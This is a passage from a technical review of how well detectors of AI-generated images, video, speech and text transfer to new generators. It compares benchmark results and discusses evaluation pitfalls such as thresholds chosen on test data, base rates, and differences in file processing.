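The best possible threshold always looks good because it is chosen using the test images. When only two images are used to set the threshold, the result depends heavily on which two the researcher picks, and accuracy on CycleGAN and StarGAN fell.

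Developers can also tune a detector to its test data by using test scores to choose augmentations, training length or a checkpoint. Giakoumoglou and colleagues chose their checkpoint by its score on Chameleon, so Chameleon is not an independent test of their detector. Their other test generators are still unseen, because none of them appear in any training data.

A useful test report gives accuracy on real samples and on each generator's fakes, all at one threshold fixed in advance. An average over generators can hide a complete failure on one of them, and overall accuracy can hide a detector that gives everything the same label. Reporting AUC as well can reveal a badly placed threshold, which shows up as high AUC with low accuracy. Ren and colleagues found several cases with an AUC above 80% and accuracy below 50%.

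### When few of the images are generated

Most test sets have about as many generated images as real ones, but generated images may be a much smaller share of the ordinary uploads an operator checks. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 images are generated, and that a detector catches 90% of generated images and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. It flags 90 of the 100 generated images and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged images are generated.

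| | Half generated | 1% generated |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images caught | 4,500 of 5,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Real images flagged | 250 of 5,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Share of flagged images that are generated | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. If $\pi$ is the share of generated images, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged images that are generated is

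$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

If 1% of images are generated and a detector catches 90% of them, its false-alarm rate must be about 0.9% or lower for at least half of the flagged images to be generated. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that labels every image real would score 99%.

Average precision (AP) depends on the share of test images that are generated, because precision does. Wang and colleagues are therefore mistaken in describing it as insensitive to that share. A random ranking gives an AP of about 50% when half of the images are generated and about 1% when 1% are. AUC, accuracy on real images and accuracy on generated images do not depend on the share, so an operator can combine the two accuracies with an estimate of how common generated images are.

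### What has to stay the same

A drop in a detector's performance can be blamed on a new generator only if the following stay the same:

- the detector's weights, its threshold, and the way it crops or resizes images;
- the real photographs;
- the subjects and prompts, and the way researchers select images from each generator's output;
- the size, file format and compression history of the images, including any processing by a website;
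- the proportion of generated images, if the score depends on it.

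## When transfer breaks down: what the measurements show

The largest comparisons published in 2026 change several of these conditions at once, adding new generators and usually also new photographs, prompts and file processing. Many of their overall scores are close to random guessing, but for different reasons. Separate error rates for real and generated images help identify the reason, as do results for the same generator in more than one collection.

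### Released detectors on recent images

Ren and colleagues tested released detectors on images from 291 generators. The best detector, from *Community Forensics*, averaged 75.0% accuracy over 12 datasets. The worst, a version of Wang and colleagues' CNN classifier, averaged 37.5%. The detectors' rankings changed greatly from one dataset to the next. The rank correlation between two datasets (1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders) ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52.

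An average below 50% is odd, because a detector that labels every image real would score 50% on a balanced test. Ren and colleagues describe their test sets as balanced, but some results suggest that a few sets contained mostly generated images. On the test images from *Community Forensics*, for example, UnivFD scored 0.2% and SAFE 3.2%. The 37.5% average may therefore reflect missed fakes much more than false alarms.

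The published figures also contain inconsistencies, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure. The paper gives the best detector's average as 75.0% in one place and 78.0% in another, and the scores it lists for that detector's original release average 81.3%. Nine detectors have the same accuracy, to three digits, on Chameleon as on an unrelated set of images from six diffusion models, which suggests copying errors.

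Ren and colleagues conclude that a detector's training data predicted its success better than its architecture did. Their main evidence comes from AIDE, a detector released in three versions with the same design. On a dataset covering 46 generators, the version trained on GenImage kept moderate accuracy, while the one trained on ProGAN failed almost completely, scoring about 50 points lower.

In their results for DRCT, by contrast, the score depended more on the network than on the training data. On the images from six diffusion models, the CLIP-based versions scored 97.9% after training on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 96.4% after training on Stable Diffusion 2. The CNN-based versions scored 70.8% and 67.4%. Changing the network changed the score by at least 27 points, and changing the training data changed it by at most 3.4. The two training generators are closely related, though, so this was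 a small change in the data.

The most plausible reason for the leading detector's success is that its training images came from thousands of generators. Ren and colleagues also credit an ensemble of five models, but *Community Forensics* describes a single vision transformer.

AIGI-26, the benchmark by Ding and colleagues, covers only generators from 2025 and 2026. The 15 official checkpoints they tested scored between 38.8% and 55.4%. The table lists six of them, including FreqNet, which analyzes the image's spectrum, and IAPL, which adapts CLIP to each image.

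| Official checkpoint | Real accuracy | Fake accuracy | Overall | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqNet | 78.1 | 32.6 | 55.4 | 57.1 |
| UnivFD | 54.8 | 50.9 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| CNN classifier | 96.2 | 9.4 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| NPR | 98.1 | 5.4 | 51.8 | 56.5 |
| AIDE | 99.3 | 0.1 | 49.7 | 51.0 |
| IAPL | 38.6 | 39.1 | 38.8 | 41.2 |

Five of the 15 caught fewer than 1% of the generated images. No AP exceeded 59.2, so a better threshold would have helped little.

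File processing may explain part of this. Ding and colleagues saved every image as a JPEG at quality 100, with colour stored at reduced resolution. This removes the usual format difference between real and generated images, but it also disturbs detectors that are sensitive to compression, such as AIDE, which tends to label compressed images real, and NPR, which depends on tiny differences between neighbouring pixels. Compression is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because UnivFD is much less sensitive to it and still ranked the images almost at random.

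### Whether a detectable trace remains

New generators may leave nothing to find, or they may leave something that older detectors never learned. A standard result from statistics helps to distinguish these cases. Let $P$ be the distribution of real images and $Q$ the distribution of generated ones, and let $A$ be the set of all images that a detector labels generated. Its fake accuracy is $Q(A)$ and its real accuracy is $1-P(A)$. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the two, is

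$$\tfrac12\bigl[Q(A)+1-P(A)\bigr]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl[Q(A)-P(A)\bigr].$$

The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest value that $Q(A)-P(A)$ can take for any choice of $A$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The best balanced accuracy that any detector could reach is therefore

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Suppose that a detector measures a single feature with three possible values. The invented table shows how often each value occurs.

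| Feature value | Photographs | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Medium | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| High | 10% | 70% | 10% |

The best rule for the old generator labels an image as generated only when its value is high, which gives a balanced accuracy of 80%. On the new generator, the same rule catches 10% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the photographs, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The new generator's images still carry a trace, but it appears at medium values, and a rule that labels those values as generated would reach 70%.

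The formula also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance, which is at least $2b-1$ if any detector reaches a balanced accuracy of $b$ on new images. Ding and colleagues retrained the detectors on 12,660 AIGI-26 images and tested them on the other 240,540. The accuracy of the 2019 CNN design rose from 52.8% to 84.8%. The best result, 88.5%, came from their own small network, MAFDNet, which combines several filtered versions of the image with measurements of its spectrum. The distance between the two classes in AIGI-26 is therefore at least 0.77, so the older checkpoints failed even though detectable differences remained.

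However, total variation covers every difference between the two sets, including differences in how researchers prepared them. Ding and colleagues cropped and resized the photographs to eight standard sizes but generated most of the fakes directly at those sizes, so retrained detectors may have learned to recognise resizing. One of MAFDNet's inputs, the difference between an image and a copy that has been shrunk and enlarged again, could reveal resizing. Removing this input lowered accuracy to 81.3%, but removing any of the other filtered inputs had a similar effect, so the drop is only weak evidence that MAFDNet relied on signs of resizing.

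### Missed fakes and false alarms

The retrained detectors lost most of their gains on images from other collections. On DailyBench, which has images from seven generators, the CNN scored 66.1% and MAFDNet 69.8%. On Treasure-37, which covers 37 generators, they scored 68.0% and 68.3%.

The errors behind these scores differ from those Thakur and colleagues found when they tested AI-art detectors on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The table compares each detector's accuracy on images like its training data with its accuracy on the new test set. ConvNeXt is a modern CNN, used here for its frozen features.

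| Detector | New test set | Real accuracy | Fake accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP features | Stable Diffusion 3.5 art | 99.7 → 99.8 | 99.7 → 56.8 |
| ConvNeXt features | Stable Diffusion 3.5 art | 97.3 → 97.3 | 97.3 → 55.6 |
| Retrained CNN | DailyBench | 83.1 → 48.8 | 86.6 → 83.5 |
| MAFDNet | DailyBench | 89.7 → 74.3 | 87.3 → 65.3 |

In the art study, the human works in the test came from the same collection as those in training, and accuracy on them stayed level, so nearly all of the drop in accuracy comes from the generated images. Thakur and colleagues derived their prompts from human artworks, which kept the subjects similar, and fixed the threshold in advance. The new generator is the likely cause of the drop, although differences in the size or processing of the generated files could also contribute.

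The retrained CNN had the opposite problem on DailyBench. It detected almost as many generated images as before, but labelled half of the real ones as generated. It had apparently learned to recognise real images by features specific to the photographs in AIGI-26, or to how Ding and colleagues had prepared them. MAFDNet had both problems on DailyBench, but mainly false alarms on Treasure-37. Its accuracy on real images there was 52.6%, so it could not have scored above about 76% even if it had detected every fake.

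The evidence suggests that recent generated images still differ from real ones in ways a detector can learn, but that a detector trained on one collection transfers poorly to another. It does not show that the traces always change from one generator to the next.

### Generator family and final decoder

Giakoumoglou and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of individual generators. They tested every generator against the same five collections of photographs, so differences between rows in the table below cannot come from the real images. The figures are AUC. The retrained versions and FOX all learned from XPlainVerse, a dataset in which 98.4% of the fakes are photographs edited by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

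| Generator | RINE, released | RINE, retrained | SPAI, released | SPAI, retrained | B-Free, released | FOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 91.5 | 82.0 | 99.0 | 81.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SDXL | 86.5 | 98.5 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 30.7 | 79.5 | 61.2 | 73.2 | 92.7 | 96.1 |
| FLUX.1 | 68.1 | 93.8 | 80.0 | 91.9 | 93.9 | 99.9 |
| GigaGAN | 93.4 | 80.1 | 92.9 | 89.9 | 96.4 | 99.8 |
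| Midjourney 7 | 63.7 | 86.3 | 83.7 | 79.0 | 92.7 | 96.6 |
| Firefly | 70.7 | 86.0 | 87.6 | 84.7 | 99.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 42.7 | 76.1 | 78.0 | 73.0 | 66.8 | 94.9 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 29.4 | 74.8 | 63.7 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 33.5 | 93.8 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 96.7 | 97.3 |

Generator family predicts these results poorly. RINE, trained on ProGAN images, scores highest on GigaGAN, another GAN, but does nearly as well on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SPAI, trained on images from a latent diffusion model, has an AUC of 92.9% on GigaGAN but only 61.2% on Stable Diffusion 3, which is also a latent diffusion model.

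A new decoder could explain the drop in detection performance between SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Stable Diffusion 3's autoencoder, like FLUX's, preserves more fine detail than the older ones. RINE's AUC of 30.7%, well below chance, would make sense if it had learned to associate such detail with photographs, as Rajan and Lee found a different classifier had.

But besides changing the decoder, Stable Diffusion 3 replaced the convolutional denoising network with a transformer, and its test images came from a different collection than SDXL's. RINE also did much better on FLUX.1 than on Stable Diffusion 3, although their autoencoders are similar. The earlier experiments that changed only the autoencoder remain the best evidence that decoders matter.

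FOX shows a similar gap between two versions of one product, with an AUC of 99.9% on FLUX.1 and 53.6% on FLUX.2 Klein, a small version of FLUX.2. AIGI-26 includes an even smaller version of Klein, and MAFDNet reached 79.6% on it after training on some of its images. By the bound above, the total variation distance between those images and the photographs is at least 0.59. Unless the two Klein versions or their test sets differ greatly, FOX probably missed a trace it could have learned.

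### Release date

In Ren and colleagues' tests, the detectors' average accuracy fell from about 79% on generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those from 2024, though a few detectors still did very well on some recent generators. Most of the detectors tested had been trained on older images, so a generator's release date also roughly indicated how far its images were from the training data.

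The retrained versions of RINE and SPAI help to separate the effect of a generator's age from the effect of its difference from the training data. Training on recent images raised RINE's AUC on Nano Banana Pro from 33.5% to 93.8%, but lowered it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 91.5% to 82.0%. SPAI's AUC also rose on Nano Banana Pro and fell on Stable Diffusion 1.4. If newer images were just harder to detect, training on them should not have made older ones harder to detect. Shared components or processing may have contributed to the gains on Nano Banana Pro, since it and Gemini 2.0 Flash both come from Google.

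Release date also matters much less when detectors are trained on a recent source. Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared the mean AUC across all 33 generators in their extended test with the mean AUC across the 14 released after December 2024.

| Detector, trained on XPlainVerse | All 33 generators | 14 newest |
|---|---|---|
| FOX | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| B-Free | 91.6 | 88.8 |
| DINO-MAC | 91.5 | 85.6 |
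| RINE | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| SPAI | 82.2 | 82.5 |

The largest drop is about six points, for DINO-MAC, another detector built on DINOv3. SPAI does not drop at all. All five detectors were trained on the same data, and their developers or testers used Chameleon to choose the checkpoints. These figures measure ranking, whereas Ren and colleagues' figures measure accuracy at a fixed threshold, so the two declines are not directly comparable.

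### Open and closed generators

Ren and colleagues report mean accuracy of 18% on Firefly 4, 19% on Imagen 4, 21% on FLUX.1-dev, 24% on Midjourney 7 and 31% on DALL-E 3, compared with 87% on ProGAN and 73% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They emphasise the difficulty of commercial generators, but the difficult generators are also the recent ones, and they include FLUX.1-dev, whose weights anyone can download.

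Closed generators were easier to detect than open ones once detectors had examples to learn from. On AIGI-26, MAFDNet's accuracy averaged 93.7% over the ten closed generators and 85.3% over the 16 open ones. Its lowest scores were on two open models, SANA-1.5 (75.1%) and ERNIE-Image (76.0%), while it reached 96.8% on the closed GPT-Image-2. Closed generators evidently can leave strong traces, or their operators may process images in a recognisable way.

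Detector developers cannot use a closed generator's autoencoder to make matched training pairs. This may be why B-Free, which was trained using only Stable Diffusion 2.1, reached just 66.8% AUC on GPT-Image-1.5 and 73.1% on GPT-Image-2. Lack of access cannot be the whole reason, because it reached 96.7% on Nano Banana Pro and 99.9% on Firefly, which are also closed.

### Processing and the source of the images

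Some generators appear in both AIGI-26 and DailyBench, so a detector trained on AIGI-26 has already learned from their images. If new generators were the main cause of MAFDNet's drop in accuracy, it should have stayed as accurate on images from the generators in both datasets.

| DailyBench generator | In MAFDNet's training data | Accuracy on AIGI-26 | Accuracy on DailyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | Yes | 97.0 | 62.8 |
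| GPT-Image-2 | Yes | 96.8 | 79.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Yes | 79.5 | 68.5 |
| Z-Image | Faster version only | 91.4 | 62.4 |
| FLUX.2 | Small version only | 79.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | No | – | 81.6 |
| FLUX.1 | No | – | 74.0 |

The detector's best result on DailyBench was on Qwen-Image-2512, which was not in its training data, although a later Qwen model was. On Nano Banana 2, its accuracy fell 34 points to 62.8%. Worse accuracy on real images explains only part of this drop. The detector labelled 74.3% of DailyBench's real images correctly, so the overall score means it caught only about half of the Nano Banana 2 images. On Treasure-37, it fell from 84.7% to 57.6% on Midjourney 7 and from 91.4% to 66.4% on Nano Banana Pro, two more generators from its training data.

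The source of the training images may be responsible. Ding and colleagues took the fakes for five generators, including Nano Banana 2, from an existing collection called T2I-CoReBench. MAFDNet scored at least 95.5% on all five, but reached that level on only two of the other 21. The reused images came from different kinds of prompts and may have been processed differently. If the detector learned to recognise that source, its 97.0% on Nano Banana 2 partly reflected its ability to spot T2I-CoReBench images, and it would not have had that clue on DailyBench.

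Processing can also weaken a trace that a detector has learned. When Ding and colleagues blurred the test images, MAFDNet's accuracy fell from about 88% to 60% at a blur of one pixel, and to near chance at two. Applying the same blur to all images can never increase the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated images, but it may leave it unchanged. Some of the accuracy loss may therefore occur because the detector wasn't trained on blurred images, rather than because the trace is missing. Researchers would have to retrain the detector on blurred images to find out.

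### Reconstruction methods in these tests

None of these four studies tested DIRE or AEROBLADE. The closest method in Ren and colleagues' comparison is DRCT, which trains on photographs rebuilt by a diffusion model but does not rebuild the image it classifies. Its four released versions averaged between 51% and 72%. Giakoumoglou and colleagues included B-Free, which uses regenerated photographs in the same way. Its released version had a mean AUC of 93.3% over 14 generators.

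For AIGI-26, Ding and colleagues took 13 detector implementations from AIGIBench, an earlier benchmark, and three from elsewhere. They note that even training on AIGIBench's 144,000 ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images does not ensure reliable detection of recent generators. All 16 detectors are classifiers, so these tests do not measure whether reconstruction-error methods transfer any better to the generators of 2026. For slightly older generators, the evidence on reconstruction still comes from the smaller studies described earlier, whose results for AEROBLADE conflict.

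### Where transfer holds

FOX reached an AUC of at least 99% on eight of the 14 generators in the main comparison, including GigaGAN, DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1. Its training fakes were nearly all edited photographs from one Google model, so it had to generalize to other generator families and other types of image. B-Free scored 96.7% on Nano Banana Pro, even though the detector dates from 2024 and its training fakes came from a much older model. Both detectors combine a strong pretrained encoder with training fakes that keep most of a real photograph's content. The retrained versions of weaker detectors also use such fakes, which suggests that the encoder matters too.

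Transfer can also vary with the subject or style of the images from one generator. On average, Thakur and colleagues' detectors caught 75.8% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's imitations of ukiyo-e, the Japanese woodblock style, but only 33.7% of its realist paintings. The researchers suggest that ukiyo-e's flat colours and bold outlines make the fakes easier to recognise. Ukiyo-e was the easiest style to detect and also the one the generator imitated least accurately. KID, a statistical distance between the generated images and the human works, was 0.067 for ukiyo-e and between 0.018 and 0.027 for the other nine styles.

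FOX's threshold transferred less well than its ranking of images. Over all 33 generators, its mean AUC was 96.1% and its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 89.8%. On Firefly, its AUC was 90.0%, but its accuracy was only 58.7%. Giakoumoglou and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated scores.

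## The same problem in video, audio and text

New video, speech and text generators also keep appearing after developers have built detectors. A video is a series of images, so developers can at least run an image detector on its frames. Speech and text need separate detectors, but researchers test these for transfer in much the same way as image detectors.

### Image detectors on video frames

*Beyond Deepfake Images* (Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 image detectors on clips from four video generators: Luma, CogVideo, VideoCrafter 1 and Stable Video Diffusion. The detectors had AUCs of 89.1% to 99.6% on still images, but their average AUCs across the four video generators were 50.0% to 69.8%.

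Compression may have been one cause, because most video files use a lossy standard such as H.264, which could erase the traces that image detectors rely on. To test this, Vahdati and colleagues retrained eight detectors on still images compressed with H.264. Mean AUC on video rose by only about 5 points, and the best detector averaged 74.4%. When they trained the same eight networks on video frames, the averages rose to between 93.4% and 98.3%, so the frames evidently contained usable traces that the image detectors had never learned. Spectra support this explanation, since several image generators leave a regular grid, while Luma can build scenes without upsampling and so need not leave one.

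The networks trained on video had also learned from real footage like that in the test, which may explain part of their gain. Vahdati and colleagues avoided this problem in a leave-out test that used real footage from the same collections throughout. They trained their best network on three of the generators and tested it on the fourth. AUC averaged 99.0% on the three generators used in training and 72.7% on the one left out.

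They then trained the network on all four generators and tested it on three others, before and after fine-tuning it on less than a minute of video from each of the three. The table gives AUC.

| New generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | 53.0 | 98.2 |
| Pika | 62.0 | 98.9 |
| VideoCrafter 2 | 93.9 | 99.6 |

VideoCrafter 2 was easy to detect from the start, probably because its predecessor was in the training set. The Sora test used only 38 generated clips. If those clips came from the same source as the fine-tuning clips, the network may have learned something about how that source processes video.

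### DIRE applied to each frame

*Turns Out I'm Not Real* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) extended DIRE to video with a detector called DIVID, which computes a difference image for every frame. A CNN extracts features from the frames and difference images, and an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step of a sequence to the next, combines these features over time.

The training set had 1,000 real clips and 1,000 from Stable Video Diffusion, one generated from a frame of each real clip. The table compares accuracy on Stable Video Diffusion with mean accuracy on the unseen generators Gen-2, Pika and Sora.

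| Input | Network | Training generator | Unseen generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | CNN | 90.16 | 67.84 |
| Frames | CNN and LSTM | 90.16 | 70.89 |
| Difference images | CNN | 92.74 | 55.48 |
| Difference images | CNN and LSTM | 93.68 | 67.30 |
| Both (DIVID) | CNN and LSTM | 91.33 | 71.58 |

With a CNN alone, the difference images worked better than ordinary frames on the training generator and much worse on the others. In the full detector, adding them to the frames raised accuracy on unseen generators by 0.69 points. Nearly all of that gain came from Pika, whose test set had 214 clips, while accuracy on Gen-2 fell slightly. For the methods compared with DIVID, the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on the unseen generators, so those methods' figures are somewhat optimistic. File formats had caused DIRE's misleading results on still images, but the researchers don't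 report checking the formats of the difference images.

### Newer video benchmarks

In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) introduced AIGVDBench, which covers 31 video generators. They trained each detector only on Open-Sora 2.0 and saved all videos with H.264. The table gives mean AUC for four image detectors and DeCoF, which detects inconsistencies between frames. The middle column includes the training generator.

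| Detector | Open-Sora 2.0 | 20 open-source sets | 11 closed-source sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN classifier | 100 | 85.6 | 70.6 |
| UnivFD | 100 | 85.7 | 65.3 |
| NPR | 100 | 68.8 | 52.4 |
| Effort | 100 | 87.5 | 94.1 |
| DeCoF | 99.9 | 82.6 | 72.9 |

Perfect scores on the training generator were almost no help in predicting which detector would transfer best. Effort, which fine-tunes a small part of CLIP, did better on closed generators than on open ones. However, Ma and colleagues collected many of the closed generators' clips from demonstrations and user posts, without controlling their subject or resolution, so the closed and open tests also differ in content.

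Effort's success depended on its training data. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested a version trained on face-manipulated videos and measured an AUC of 44.0%. Their benchmark contains 271 real videos of people speaking and 2,420 clips from seven recent generators, with matched prompts, length, resolution and compression. The best of nine face-trained detectors reached 69.7%. The generated clips differed from these detectors' training data in the kind of fake as well as the generator, since only the faces were fake in the manipulated training videos.

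Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison with crisis footage in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They gave nine generators the first frame and a description of each of 1,830 real clips, then compressed the real and generated clips with H.264. Averaged across seven detectors, AUC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3% depending on the generator. In 26 of the 63 detector-generator pairs, AUC was below 50%, meaning the detector tended to score real clips as more suspicious than generated ones. Mean AUC was even lower, at 33.4%, for clips generated from text alone, so the real first frames were not the main obstacle.

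Both benchmarks include clips made from still images with a version of the generator LTX. UnivFD's AUC on these clips was 89.9% in AIGVDBench and 51.2% in the crisis benchmark. An unfamiliar generator family cannot explain that gap, because the family is the same in both. Differences in the real footage, the version of LTX or the processing must have contributed.

Some newer detectors do much better in their developers' own tests. *EA-Swin* (2026) reports 97.4% accuracy on unseen video generators, compared with 98.7% on familiar ones. *Mind the Rift* (2026) held out each of seven generators in turn and detected an average of 97.87% of the held-out generator's clips. That average covers only generated clips, all from one collection, VidProM. ReStraV, another video detector, had an AUC of 98.6% on VidProM but between 42.5% and 68.3% on the crisis benchmark. Held-out generators may also be related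 to generators in the training set, and *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) states that its own split does not always separate generator families.

### Synthetic speech

Many speech generators first compute a spectrogram, a map of how strong each frequency is over time. A component called a vocoder then turns the spectrogram into sound, much as an image decoder turns a code into pixels. A detector may therefore learn the traces that one vocoder leaves and miss speech from another vocoder, or from a system built differently.

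Speech researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and random scores give about 50%. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) trained twelve kinds of detector on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection, then tested them on its evaluation set and on 37.9 hours of real and fake recordings of 58 public figures, collected from the web.

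| Detector | EER, ASVspoof | EER, web recordings |
|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST | 1.2 | 37.2 |
| RawNet2, four-second clips | 4.4 | 33.9 |
| ResNet18, log spectrogram | 7.4 | 80.2 |

The ASVspoof evaluation set contains synthesis systems absent from training, and the best detectors handled them well when the voices came from the same studio collection. When Müller and colleagues added the evaluation set to RawNet2's training data, its EER on the web recordings was still 33.1%. Training on more synthesis systems did not help, which suggests that unfamiliar recording conditions caused much of the failure. However, the web fakes also came from unfamiliar systems, so the test does not fully separate the two causes.

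*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset with far more speakers than earlier editions, recorded in varied surroundings, and with fakes that attackers tested on stand-in detectors. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) reports that the dataset uses eight synthesis systems for training, eight for development and sixteen attacks for evaluation, with varied compression of both real and fake speech. The attacks badly weakened the organisers' baseline detectors, but competitors' entries did substantially better. Some attacks were designed to fool detectors, so the baselines' drop in performance does not measure transfer alone.

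In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), a speech deepfake detector's performance fell sharply on eight recent text-to-speech systems that were not in its training data. The paper attributes the drop to training on vocoder-based systems, which led the detector to rely on a narrow set of spectral clues.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested video, audio and image detectors on material that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites. Its fakes include fully generated items, face swaps and altered lip movements. The table gives each detector's AUC on its original test data and on the new collection, before and after fine-tuning on 60% of the collection. DistilDIRE is a smaller, faster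 detector derived from DIRE.

| Medium | Detector | Original tests | New collection | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 96 | 63 | 82 |
| Audio | AASIST | 100 | 43 | 91 |
| Audio | P3 | 100 | 58 | 92 |
| Image | UnivFD | 94 | 56 | 56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 99 | 52 | 56 |
| Image | NPR | 98 | 53 | 73 |

Before fine-tuning, UnivFD and P3 labelled almost everything fake, while NPR caught only 29% of the fakes. Fine-tuning helped audio detectors most, perhaps because the image set was small. However, the fine-tuned detectors were trained and tested on data from the same collection, so their scores do not measure transfer to later generators.

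The best commercial detectors had AUCs of 79% on video, 93% on audio and 90% on images. The audio figure is probably too high because, when sources could not settle whether a recording was fake, the labellers marked it fake only if at least two commercial detectors flagged it and it had audible signs of being fake. The collection also over-represents hard cases, since many users submitted items they could not judge themselves, and it does not identify the generators. Background music also lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned audio detectors by about 18%.

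### Generated text

Text detectors have to rely on patterns in the words. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on more than six million texts from 11 language models. The detectors could fail on text from unseen models, or when a model used different settings for choosing the next word, such as a penalty on repetition. Similarly, guidance, a setting in image generators, made latent diffusion images harder to detect.

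Text detectors can transfer very well between language models when the kind of writing stays the same. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained detectors on ChatGPT's answers in HC3, a question-and-answer collection. Changing the collection hurt detection more than changing the generator. A detector based on the language model RoBERTa had an AUC of 97.6% to 99.3% on HC3 answers from five unseen models. Another, based on DeBERTa, scored only 49.9% to 60.7% on answers from a different collection, ELI5, whichever model had written them.

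The five unseen models were small and open, and detectors give less consistent results on newer commercial models. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) compared two classifiers trained on different collections. One missed few texts from DeepSeek and Gemini but failed on GPT-5.2. The other did well on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek but missed many texts from Gemini. The test contained no human writing, so it could not measure either classifier's false alarm rate.

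### Rewriting as a form of reconstruction

Raidar (Mao et al., 2024) detects generated text by asking a language model to rewrite a passage and measuring how much it changes. *Counter Turing Test (CT²)* (2024) explains that language models tend to change generated text less than human text. Raidar measures the change by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the rewrite. For example, 60 edits to a 400-character human passage would be a 15% change, while 12 edits to a generated passage of the same length would be a 3% change.

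The amount a model changes a text when rewriting it serves the same purpose as reconstruction error, with a small change counting as evidence that a model wrote the original. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) adds the hypothesis that a model changes its own text least, which would help identify the source. AEROBLADE uses the smallest reconstruction error in the same way. The two methods probably also share a weakness, because a plain, well-edited human paragraph may need little rewriting, just as a photo of a clear sky has little detail to reconstruct.

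Raidar's signal arises differently from AEROBLADE's. An image autoencoder loses detail even when trained to copy its input exactly, whereas a language model can copy any passage perfectly if prompted to, whoever wrote it. Raidar gets a signal only by prompting for a rewrite, so the signal depends on the prompt's wording and the model's stylistic habits. Its expected transfer to unseen generators relies on different language models having similar stylistic tendencies, while AEROBLADE needs the generator's own decoder or a very similar one. If a user asked a generator for rough, informal prose, a rewriting model might change that prose as much as it changes human text.

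### Which image findings carry over

Large pretrained models help with speech as they do with images, though the choice of model matters. In *A robust audio deepfake detection system via multi-view feature* (2024), features from HuBERT, a pretrained speech model, gave an EER of 27.48% on Müller and colleagues' web recordings, while every set of handcrafted features gave an EER above 50%. Features from Whisper, a speech model pretrained on 680,000 hours of audio, transferred poorly. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) combined pretrained models with augmentation and beat the top single system of the ASVspoof 5 challenge.

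Dataset flaws are also a shared problem. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls unseen generation methods the hardest problem in its field and warns that detectors will exploit any flaw in a dataset, which inflates their results. *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) found that balancing the sources of real speech against the generators was the key to good results on other datasets. For video, *Seeing What Matters* (2025) makes fake training clips by passing real ones through a video autoencoder, which extends the matched-pair method from images.

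Other findings about images have not been tested in these media. None of these studies kept the content fixed and changed only the decoder or vocoder, as Rajan and Lee did with copies of the same photographs. Passing one set of recordings through several vocoders would do this for speech. The sink class is also unconfirmed outside images, because the studies report AUC and EER, which do not show whether a detector at its normal threshold misses fakes or flags real items. The studies also did not try AEROBLADE's approach on speech, which would involve measuring how well a generator's own vocoder or audio codec reproduces a recording.
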